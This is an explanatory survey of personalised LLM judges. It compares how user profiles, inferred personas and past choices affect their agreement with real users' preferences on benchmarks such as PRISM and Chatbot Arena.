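# LLM judges that see a user's preference history, and what this does to win-rates for personalised responses

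## What a personalised LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model that compares or scores other language models' responses in place of a person. Developers use LLM judges because asking people is slow and expensive, and because most chatbot requests have no single correct answer that a simple program could check. A personalised judge evaluates responses for one particular user. Its prompt contains information about that user, often a preference history (a record of what the user wrote, chose or rejected in earlier conversations). Developers use its verdicts to find out whether adapting an assistant to its users helps.

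### From one request to a total

An LLM judge usually compares responses in pairs. A developer sends the same request to two systems, such as an assistant with a memory of the user and the same assistant without it. A script puts the request and both responses into a prompt for the judge, under neutral labels such as A and B, with instructions to pick the better response and answer in a format the script can read. Many prompts also require a short explanation before the verdict, and many allow a tie. The script repeats this over hundreds of requests and calculates a win-rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins.

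A judge may favour whichever response comes first, so careful developers run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, counted a win only when the same response won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie.

That 2023 paper also established the method's reputation. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 agreed with a person in 85% of comparisons, and two people agreed with each other in 81%. Both figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers. When all of those count as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for random guessing.

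Many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened, and one of the six models was a base model with no training as a chat assistant. The people were also judging general quality, and a good argument can probably change someone's mind about that more easily than about a personal preference, such as a liking for short replies. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

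Within a year, researchers who were fitting models to individual users had borrowed the method. They needed a score, and they could get one by adding a description of the user to the judge's prompt. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, objected that hardly anyone had checked whether the high agreement carried over, since the closest MT-Bench had come to testing personalisation was role-play of simple characters such as a doctor. They found much lower agreement when judges worked from descriptions of users.

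### What a generic judge is missing

A generic judge receives the request and the two responses but no information about the user, so apart from hints in the request's wording, it can rely only on general patterns of preference. If two users send the same request but prefer different responses, the judge receives the same prompt both times, and a consistent verdict will be wrong for one of them. A stronger model does not fix this, because the prompt lacks the information needed to tell the two users apart.

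Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, give the example of a software developer who wants concise answers with code and a creative writer who wants elaborate ones. To see how much real people differ, they took votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 users with at least 25 votes, then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change after every vote, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, which estimates each model's strength from all the votes at once.

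Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails most users, but the figure of 0.04 probably exaggerates how badly. These users had sent 59 different queries on average, and spreading that many votes over some twenty models leaves very few for any one pair. Even a user with exactly average taste would get a noisy personal ranking. It is plausible that people differ, but it is hard to tell how much from so little data.

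An invented user makes the problem concrete. Ruth has chosen between two responses on six occasions:

| Ruth asked | She chose | She rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How long to boil an egg for a soft yolk | "Six minutes, then cold water" | A four-paragraph guide to egg sizes and timings |
| How to turn down a meeting by email | A two-sentence draft | Three formal drafts with notes on tone |
| What "force majeure" means | A one-line definition | A definition with its legal history |
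| Why her bicycle gears slip | The likeliest cause and its fix | A list of nine possible causes |
| Which film to watch on Sunday | One title | Ten titles, each with a summary |
| How a variable-rate mortgage works | A long explanation with a worked example | A three-sentence summary |

Now she asks how to get ready for a job interview on Thursday. Response A is a polished 400-word plan with headings, a timetable and sample answers. Response B tells her in three sentences to reread the advert, prepare two stories about past work and check the route. Both are accurate. The prompt for a generic judge might read as follows.

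> Decide which of the two responses below the person who made the request would prefer. Consider accuracy, relevance and usefulness, and ignore the order of the responses. Give a short reason, then end with one word: A, B or tie. The request is "How should I get ready for a job interview on Thursday?" Response A is (full text of the 400-word plan). Response B is (full text of the three-sentence reply).

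The prompt for a history-conditioned judge keeps every word of this and adds a passage between the instructions and the request:

> Here are six earlier choices by the same person. Use them to work out what this person likes. In the first, the request was how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The person chose "Six minutes, then cold water" and rejected this response: (full text of the four-paragraph guide). (The other five choices follow in the same form.)

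The generic judge will quite likely pick A, which is more thorough and looks more impressive. If the prompt includes Ruth's history, five of her six past choices favour B, and only the one about the mortgage favours A. But for an interview, Ruth may want the kind of answer she chose for the mortgage rather than the kind she chose for the egg. Picking B is a sensible guess, but only Ruth's own choice can show whether it is right.

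Both prompts ask the same question so that a difference in wording can't explain a changed verdict. The standard MT-Bench prompt asks which assistant answers better, and lists depth and level of detail among the things to consider. If a developer compared it with a prompt that asks which answer Ruth would prefer, the new question could change the verdict as easily as the history could. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) avoids most of this problem because even its prompt without user information asks which response the person is more likely to prefer.

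### Choosing a response and using the history properly

A personalised LLM judge predicts which response a particular user would choose. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model given a person's past judgements can reproduce that person's judgement of a new pair. The model is scored against each person's own verdicts rather than a majority view, and the person's reasons for choosing don't affect the score.

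A developer may instead want to know whether a response makes proper use of what the assistant knows about the user. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the earlier dialogue and a single response, and asks whether the response uses the information appropriately, gives too little weight to information that applies (UNDER), or gives information too much weight or uses information that does not apply (OVER). In the paper's running example, a user first insists on online-only options and later switches to a hybrid preference. A response that still looks for online-only options relies on a preference the user did state but no longer holds. The researchers take the correct verdict from a specification they fix before generating the dialogue, not from anyone's choice between two responses.

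The two questions can have different answers for the same response. If Ruth is nervous about Thursday and picks the long plan, a judge that predicted she would pick B was wrong, but a reviewer could still reasonably hold that the plan gave too little weight to her usual preference for brevity. If response B opened with a remark about her mortgage, it would be a plain case of OVER, but she might still choose it because it is short. A win-rate built from predicted choices therefore doesn't show whether the winning assistant handles its users' information well.

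### Whose judgement counts

Dong and colleagues divide human evaluation into first-person judgements, made by the user for whom the response was personalised, and third-person judgements, made by someone else working from a description of that user. An LLM judge with a user's preference history in its prompt is in the third-person position, because it too works from information about the user.

The user's own judgement is the standard because a preference is a fact about the user. Ruth can misclick, or choose differently on another day, but an outsider who disagrees with her about her preferences has no better evidence. Outsiders are also poor at inferring preferences. Dong and colleagues gave crowd workers descriptions of real survey respondents and asked them to infer how each respondent had answered, on 300 items with three workers per item. The majority answer was right 63.3% of the time,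 where guessing between two options would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 62.3% on the same items, so an LLM judge can match human outsiders and still be wrong about the user in more than a third of cases.

A judge's "agreement with humans" therefore means little unless we know who those humans were. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people compare personalised responses with generic ones. People found the personalised response no better in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated the personalised responses higher. But the raters were recruited annotators who saw a profile of the user. The real users came from existing chat logs, chiefly WildChat, and could be told apart only by hashed IP addresses. The result is good evidence that LLM judges disagree with human outsiders, but it cannot show which of them the users would have agreed with.

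### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Testing a judge against users' own judgements requires a dataset in which identifiable users each made several choices about their own conversations. Most tests use one or both of the same two datasets.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Each filled in a survey about their background and values and was then asked to hold six conversations, with two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden number from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation and offered two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues told the models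 to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which means PRISM contains little evidence about a preference like Ruth's.

Chatbot Arena does not recruit its participants. A visitor types a request, and the platform chooses two models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns the models' names only afterwards. The site opened in May 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which supports using them to rank models overall. They are harder to use for personalisation because there is so little data on each visitor.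 The public release that both Gârbacea and colleagues and Ryan and colleagues used holds 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Ryan and colleagues filtered both datasets to keep only the pairs that can test a personalised judge. They dropped users with fewer than five pairs. They then used a language model to remove requests on which reasonable people could not disagree, such as sorting a list of numbers. Finally, they ran five LLM judges without user information on the remaining pairs and removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

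| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Users left | 131 | about 720 |
| Pairs left | 1,338 | 16,705 |
| Median pairs per user | 7 | 22 |
| Median conversations per user | 7 | 5 |

The PRISM figure of 22 pairs represents less preference data than it appears to. Four answers to one opening message make six pairs, so 22 pairs can come from a handful of ratings on a few topics.

On these filtered pairs, three Llama models with no information about the user picked the response the user preferred 54% to 57% of the time for Chatbot Arena and 52% to 54% for PRISM, barely above chance. This is partly because the filter removed pairs that were easy for generic judges, and one of the three models was also among the five judges used for filtering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 68% on the Arena pairs without any history, which Ryan and colleagues suspect is because it was trained on the public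 votes.

Neither dataset contains responses written for a particular user, so both can show whether a judge predicts a person's taste among ordinary responses. Those preferences are easier to collect than people's verdicts on responses made for them. The available history is short. Ryan and colleagues set aside the last 30% of each user's pairs for testing, which leaves the median Arena user with about five past choices for the judge to learn from and two to test it on.

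## Giving the judge a profile or a summary of the user

A user's history can run to hundreds of conversations, so developers often give the judge a description of the user instead. Some descriptions list demographic facts and traits that the user has stated. Others are running lists of facts that an assistant has picked up in conversation, like ChatGPT's memory. A language model can also infer a persona from past choices, meaning a short written portrait of what the person seems to like. For Ruth, the descriptions might look like this:

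| Type of description | What the judge reads about Ruth |
|---|---|
| Demographics and stated traits | Woman, 41, nurse, university degree, lives in Leeds. Wants an assistant to be honest. |
| Remembered facts | Owns a bicycle with slipping gears. Is looking into a variable-rate mortgage. Turned down a meeting by email. |
| Inferred persona | Likes short, direct answers to everyday questions and fuller ones about money. |

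The two answers about her interview differ mainly in length, and only the persona mentions length. But the persona is a guess based on six choices, and a judge that reads it can't tell whether the guess is right.

### Demographics and stated traits

Dong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of judges that work from descriptions of real people, using four datasets. In PRISM, the judge had to predict which of two chatbot responses a participant preferred. In OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions, it had to predict how a respondent had answered. Empathetic Conversation contains people's written reactions to news articles, along with their demographics and personality traits. Personal Reddit contains 500 samples of Reddit posts labelled with facts about the writer, such as location, income and sex. The judge always chose between two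 options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Agreement with the real person | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

All four models are now old. GPT-4's average of 72.5% also drops to 65% without Personal Reddit, a task where the description often gives away the answer. Dong and colleagues compare it to being told that someone enjoys outdoor activities, then choosing between "I love hiking" and a preference for films at home.

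The researchers attribute the low scores largely to what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a description can be accurate and still contain nothing relevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in guessing what they like to drink. Adding facts helps only if some of them are relevant to the request, and a developer rarely knows in advance what a user will ask. Empathetic Conversation is probably the clearest case, because its makers chose articles that provoke sympathy, so people of very different ages and personalities wrote similar things.

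The higher scores on PRISM may come more from differences between the responses than from the user descriptions. In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues told GPT-4 only each participant's religion. It still agreed with participants about 73% of the time, as often as with the full description. The researchers suggested that one response was often so much better that anyone would prefer it. The published version instead reports tests with location, ethnicity or education alone, in which agreement fell to about 60%. There is no obvious reason why religion would be so much more informative than education, so these tests don't settle how much the descriptions contributed. Testing a generic judge on the same pairs would give a clearer answer, and later researchers did this.

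Telling a judge a user's demographics can make its ratings less like those of people in that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on rating how polite an email is, how intimate a tweet is and how offensive a Reddit comment is. Each text had about six ratings from people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each point on a five-point scale, first with no profile and then with a profile such as "woman" or "Black". They then measured how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the ratings of people in that group.

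Without a profile, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile made little difference to chat-tuned models on average, but it moved their predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. For example, one comment in the data attacks politicians who pass laws about women's bodies. When Llama 70B had a woman's profile in its prompt, it assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Of the four women who rated the comment, two chose that answer, one chose the midpoint and one chose "very offensive". Four raters are too few to prove anything, but the example shows how a model given a profile can predict a single stereotyped opinion for a group whose members disagree.

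The effect may differ when a judge chooses between two chatbot responses, which is a different task from rating a tweet. A developer who adds demographics to a judge's prompt should still check agreement for each group separately, because an unchanged average can hide a drop in agreement for some users. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite earlier findings that demographic labels predict a person's ratings less well than their own past ratings do.

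### Ties and stated confidence

Ideally, a judge would decline to choose when a description contains nothing useful. Dong and colleagues gave the judges a tie option, but the judges seldom used it, even on Empathetic Conversation, where they had very little information. GPT-4's agreement there fell from 59.1% to 41.7% with this option, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The number of ties is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge lacks enough information.

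Asking the judge to state its confidence worked better. The judge gave a number from 1 to 100 with each verdict, and the researchers treated verdicts with 80 or higher as confident. On PRISM, GPT-4 was confident in 120 of 991 comparisons. It agreed with the participant in 90.8% of those and in 70.3% of the rest. On OpinionQA, it was confident in 480 of 3,015 comparisons and agreed with the respondent in 80.4% of them. On Empathetic Conversation, it was confident in only four of 506 comparisons.

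GPT-4 was also less confident when the description had little detail. Given only location, education and ethnicity, it was confident in 115 of the PRISM comparisons and right in 90.4% of those. Given any one of the three alone, it was never confident. If a capable judge is rarely confident, the profiles probably lack information the task requires, so a developer could use the judge's confidence to spot inadequate profiles early.

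The threshold does not carry over from one model to another. Llama 3 was confident in about three-quarters of the PRISM comparisons and agreed with participants in 75.3% of them. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was confident nearly every time, and its agreement was no higher in those cases. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for each judge, using some comparisons where the users' real choices are known.

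Filtering also changes what a win-rate measures. The PRISM filter discards 88% of the comparisons, and the rest probably have an obvious answer, because either the user's tastes are clear or one response is better regardless of taste. If two assistants differ mainly in how well they handle subtle preferences, the filter could remove most of the comparisons that would show that difference.

Dong and colleagues also asked their crowd workers how confident they were. Overall, the workers and GPT-4 were about equally accurate on OpinionQA. When confident, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases (79%) and the workers in 30 of 42 (71%). Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpasses people when it is confident, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. In their fuller account of the study, the average agreement between two workers was only 0.597, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.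 GPT-4 and the workers read the same profiles, which were probably the main limit on the accuracy of both.

### Inferring a persona from past choices

A user's choices should say more about taste than age or education does, but each choice has several possible explanations. Ruth may have picked the short answer about her bicycle because she likes brevity, because she wanted a fix rather than a diagnosis, or because the long answer was badly written. Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe to sort through such explanations. It works in four steps:

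1. A language model reads one of the user's past requests and the two responses, with no information about the user. It speculates about what the user might like and predicts which response they chose. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the explanation.
2. The program repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices. Each time, it puts the surviving explanations into a judge's prompt and tests the judge on other choices by the same user, which it has held back. It keeps the set of explanations that gives the most correct predictions.
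3. From that set, the model writes a persona.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the program runs the first two steps again, this time to select the past choices that work best as examples.

The judge's final prompt contains the persona and the examples. A program also tuned the instructions for writing personas by trying many versions on a separate group of PRISM users and keeping the one whose personas most improved a judge's predictions.

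The check in the second step is sensible, but most users have too few choices for it to be strict. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven pairs. The program uses half of them to generate explanations and 20%, or one or two pairs, to check those explanations. With only one pair, about half of all worthless sets of explanations would pass by chance.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether the personas resembled the users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona was a strong match for a statement. Personas written by Llama 70B matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's statement 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but much of it would fit almost anyone. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas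 by theme, the largest groups were "Analytical Depth", "Structured Information" and "Curious Learner", which give a judge little help in distinguishing one user from another.

### How much each description helps

Ryan and colleagues compared the descriptions on PersonalRewardBench, the filtered set of Chatbot Arena and PRISM pairs from the previous section. For demographics, they used Dong and colleagues' prompt. To imitate ChatGPT's memory, they had a model write one to five insights about the user after each conversation and gave the judge the whole list. These lists can contain mistakes because models sometimes misread what users say about themselves. The table shows how often Llama judges of two sizes agreed with the user.

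| What the judge reads about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (generic judge) | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Memory | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

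On both datasets, examples of past choices help the 70B judge, while written descriptions of the user barely do. On Chatbot Arena, the persona alone scored three points below the generic judge, and adding it to the examples gained nothing. The smaller judge gained more from written descriptions than from examples on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because it is worse at inferring a preference from raw choices. It also did better with personas written under instructions tuned for the 70B model, scoring 59.2% with the persona alone and 61.6% with the persona and examples.

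The Chatbot Arena figures are too uncertain to rank the methods closely. Their 95% intervals are about four points either way, so the true figure for the 70B judge with a persona could be from 50% to 58%. The percentages are consistent with 284 test pairs, each judged in both orders. If the intervals were calculated from 568 separate results, they are too narrow, since two verdicts on the same pair are not independent. The gap between the generic judge and the judge with a persona is 17 verdicts. PRISM has many more pairs and intervals of about 1.2 points, so its results are better evidence. On PRISM, the 70B judge did no better with demographics, memory or a persona than with no information about the user, but it did clearly better with examples.

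All the scores are close to 50% partly because the filter removed every pair on which five LLM judges agreed. That was about two-thirds of the Chatbot Arena pairs that had reached that stage and over a third of the PRISM pairs. For example, suppose a judge sees 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and picks the user's choice in 50 of the easy pairs and 22 of the hard ones. Its agreement with the user is 72%, but if a filter removes the easy pairs, its agreement drops to 55%.

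The filter makes sense for testing personalisation, because a pair with one nonsensical response reveals nothing about taste. But the scores no longer show how well a judge would do on ordinary requests, and they can exaggerate how much user information helps. In the invented case, a persona that raised agreement on the hard pairs from 55% to 60% would raise overall agreement by only two percentage points. The filter can also remove the choices of people with unusual tastes. If all five judges prefer the 400-word interview plan and Ruth picks the three-sentence reply, the benchmark excludes her choice, even though a personalised judge is meant to predict such choices.

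Stronger judges benefit somewhat more from a description of the user. Ryan and colleagues tested the full SynthesizeMe prompt, with persona and examples, on seven Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The prompt improved agreement in 12 of 14 tests, usually by one to three points. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on Chatbot Arena, where the generic versions may already have been trained on the votes.

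*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of user descriptions. It tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, with different information about the same PRISM participants, using a 15% sample of the data. With no user information, o3 agreed with participants 62.4% of the time. Agreement was 63.2% with the participant's self-description, 63.3% with demographics, 63.6% with the participant's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity matter, 64.0% with a persona that o3 inferred, and 64.2% with the participant's instructions for how an AI should behave. These differences are too small to rank the descriptions, especially as the paper reports no confidence intervals. Combining the persona, the instructions and the ratings raised agreement to 66.2%, so different kinds of description seem to add to each other.

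### Personas written for the request

Ruth's six choices suggest that she doesn't always prefer the same length. She wanted one sentence on force majeure and a worked example for the mortgage. A persona written once, before the next request, has to average over such differences. Two methods from 2026 instead infer what kind of answer the user is likely to want for each request.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to turn each past choice into a list of numbers and match it to the nearest of a fixed set of patterns shared by all users. The model uses those patterns and the new request to describe what the user probably wants now, and an ordinary LLM judge reads the description. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, agreement rose from 56.3% to 59.4% on PRISM and from 64.4% to 66.1% on Chatbot Arena. The paper also tested ordinary persona summaries written by five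 general-purpose models. These raised agreement by about one or two points on PRISM, but on Chatbot Arena most of them lowered it and none raised it noticeably.

EpiPersona's advantage was largest when the new request was unlike the user's earlier ones. On such requests, SynthesizeMe and another persona-writing method lost 14 to 18 points of agreement, while EpiPersona lost about four. This supports the idea that an ordinary persona mostly captures what the user wanted in a particular kind of conversation.

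P-GenRM, from a team at Alibaba, is a language model trained to judge responses for individual users. It reads three of the user's past choices and the new request, then writes a persona for the situation and a set of weighted criteria, and scores both responses against them. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives the most weight to concrete recommendations when a user asks for music, and adds a criterion for willingness to explore several viewpoints when the same user asks about moral responsibility.

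Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate o3's reasoning in cases where o3 had reached the right verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the response that the user chose, with a smaller reward for criteria that covered the user's stated preferences. In the last stage, the researchers gradually raised the share of difficult pairs. At test time, the model can score each response many times and average the results. The best version combines 16 scores for the user with eight based on the histories of similar users.

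| Judge | User information | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 56.7% | 54.4% | Ryan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 64.2% | 55.9% | Zhang, Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | EpiPersona description | 66.1% | 59.4% | Zhang, Yuan and colleagues |
| o3 | None | 64.5% | 56.3% | Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
| o3 | SynthesizeMe | 67.7% | 58.5% | Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
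| o3 | P-GenRM's prompt | 69.1% | 63.9% | Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
| 70B reward model | None | 71.5% | 63.5% | Ryan and colleagues |
| P-GenRM, 8B | Three past choices | 72.7% | 65.3% | Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
| P-GenRM, 8B, 24 scorings | Same, plus similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% | Zhang, Lin and colleagues |

The scores in the first two rows differ by more than seven points, even though both are for the same model with no user information, on what appear to be the same Chatbot Arena pairs. The most likely reason is a difference in prompt wording or settings. The difference in scores is larger than most of the gains from personas in these studies, so only comparisons within one paper show what user information adds.

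Ryan and colleagues trained the reward model to score responses, using the recorded choices of thousands of Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. It has no information about the individual user, but it beats every untrained judge in the table on Chatbot Arena, and only o3 with P-GenRM's prompt scores slightly higher on PRISM. Learning what these two groups of users tend to like helped more than a description of the particular user. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to the reward model changed its scores by less than the margin of error.

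P-GenRM also trained on choices from these crowds, so part of its lead over o3 must come from that training. One of its developers' own tests helps separate this effect from that of the user's history. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, its agreement fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. This test is close to a control in which the judge gets another person's history, and it suggests that the user's own choices contribute several percentage points.

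The top scores, 75.9% and 68.1%, are probably a little optimistic, because they come from the best of nine combinations of scorings that Zhang, Lin and colleagues report on the same benchmark. Increasing the number of similar users from eight to 16 brought agreement back down to 72.6% and 64.6%, which suggests that the method is sensitive to this setting. The number of past choices also matters a great deal. On Chatbot Arena, agreement was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The researchers argue that three choices are the fewest that can show a consistent preference, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why a fourth would add nothing.

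The general-purpose judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may well score higher, but sparse personas will still limit them.

### Raw profiles and criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found that the form of the information also matters. Their benchmark uses Stack Exchange questions whose writers had explained in detail what they wanted to know. An earlier project had turned those explanations into lists of criteria. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them, and the judge had to pick the one that met them. The user's profile consisted of up to ten relevant questions they had asked before, with the explanations.

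Putting this raw profile in the prompt lowered accuracy. When a separate model first converted the profile into likely criteria for the new question, accuracy recovered and often exceeded that of judges with no profile. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to training, since most of the judges were trained only on requests and responses and had not learned to use a list of old questions. This may apply less to general-purpose assistants, which routinely handle long and varied prompts.

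The best score on the benchmark was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash with no information about the user. A judge without that information shouldn't score so high if the two responses differ only in personal fit. The researchers suggest that many personal criteria overlap with what most people want, and their human raters did give the rejected responses about 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and helpfulness, and the other responses nearly 5. No user chose between the responses, so the benchmark tests whether a judge can recognise what a person asked for, which is easier to define than what the person would prefer.

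## Giving the judge the user's past choices

A developer can copy some of the user's earlier comparisons into the judge's prompt as examples, as with Ruth's six choices, instead of describing the user. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay the same. This avoids losing information in a summary, but the judge has to work out the reason for each choice, and a few pairs of long responses make the prompt very long.

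### Choosing the examples

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested a judge of this kind as a rival to EpiPersona and published its prompt. Filled in with one of Ruth's choices, it would look roughly like this:

> This is one of the user's earlier choices, for reference if relevant. The conversation was about turning down a meeting by email. First response: (two-sentence draft). Second response: (full text of three formal drafts). The user's choice: First. (Other choices follow in the same form, then the current conversation and two new responses.) Use the patterns in this user's history to infer which new response they will choose. Answer only "First" or "Second".

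A search program picks the examples whose conversations most resemble the current one. For Ruth's interview, it would probably pick the email about the meeting, because both concern work. But her choice about the mortgage may be the better guide, and a search by topic is likely to miss it.

Retrieval did not help in their tests. On Chatbot Arena, a single example lowered agreement by almost five points for both judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 70B. With five examples, GPT-OSS was still two points below its score without any, and Llama matched its own. On PRISM, five examples raised agreement by 0.2 and 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The prompt may be part of the reason. It allows no text except the verdict, whereas the prompt for EpiPersona's descriptions has a field for reasoning. Llama 70B, which does not reason before it answers, therefore had to compare several pairs of long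 responses without writing out any reasoning.

Ryan and colleagues did find that examples helped their 70B judge, but SynthesizeMe picks examples by how well they work rather than by topic, and adds a model's explanation to each. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a shared topic is a weak sign that an example will be useful.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also tested ways of selecting past choices, as part of a competition to predict how individual annotators label texts. They gave GPT-4o and two other models ten of an annotator's past labels, choosing either texts similar to the new one or a sample that kept the annotator's labels in their usual proportions. The selection method made little difference. When predicting whether an annotator would call a social media reply ironic, GPT-4o was wrong 29.4% of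 the time with similar texts and 30.0% with the proportional sample, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. When predicting ratings of paraphrases, GPT-4o's average error was 13% or 14% of the scale, compared with 36% for always giving the most frequent rating.

The models were good at copying rating habits. One of the four paraphrase annotators gave a score of 0 far more often than the others. The models tended to do the same when predicting that person's scores, and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. A proportional sample, which includes each answer about as often as the annotator gave it, shows the judge these habits. A balanced sample, with equal numbers of each answer, hides them, but it leaves no most common answer in the prompt for the judge to repeat.

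### PersonaJudge

He and colleagues had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They chose examples at random and balanced them where they could. Annotators picked the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in the other, and could always answer "Neutral". Ten people did both tasks, so each task had 21 annotators. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgements, and three people judged each conversation.

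While the annotators worked, software logged their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. They later watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. A judgement took just under a minute and an explanation about five minutes.

PersonaJudge predicts an annotator's answer in two steps. The first prompt contains examples labelled "preference" or "no preference", and the judge predicts whether the annotator would prefer either of the new responses. If so, a second prompt shows examples in which the annotator preferred one response, and the judge predicts which of the new responses they would prefer. When there are at least two examples, half of those in the first prompt are labelled "no preference", and half of those in the second favour response A.

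The researchers varied the number of examples (one, two, four or eight), the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier) and the information attached to each example. Each had four options, which gave 64 settings. They drew the examples from 40 of each annotator's judgements and tested on the other 60. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33.3%.

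Averaged over all settings, examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The results depended heavily on what came with the examples:

| What the judge's prompt contains | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, logs and explanations | 46.9% | 51.0% |
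| Judgements and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Explanations probably help because they state a reason that the judge would otherwise have to guess. But few users would spend five minutes explaining a choice. Most developers have only the choices, which alone added 3.7 points on harmlessness and 0.5 on helpfulness. Adding the interface logs eliminated those gains. The logs are long lists of coordinates and timestamps, and He and colleagues suggest that a summary, such as the time spent on each part of the page, might work better.

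Giving the judge one example was no better than giving it none. Accuracy on harmlessness was 44.4% with one example, 47.2% with two, 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight. On helpfulness, it levelled off at 51.9% after four. Ryan and colleagues found no such plateau on Chatbot Arena, where each additional past choice, up to 15, added about 0.8 points. They point out that 15 choices there may cover 15 different subjects, so each one can add something new. But each step in their test also excluded users with shorter histories, so part of the rise may come from the change in users.

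The best setting overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which were 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples. These gains are probably overstated, because He and colleagues picked this setting from 64 after seeing the results. When they corrected for testing so many settings, only three of the 64 gains remained significant on harmlessness and none on helpfulness. They also drew the examples only once for each annotator and setting, so chance could have affected individual scores.

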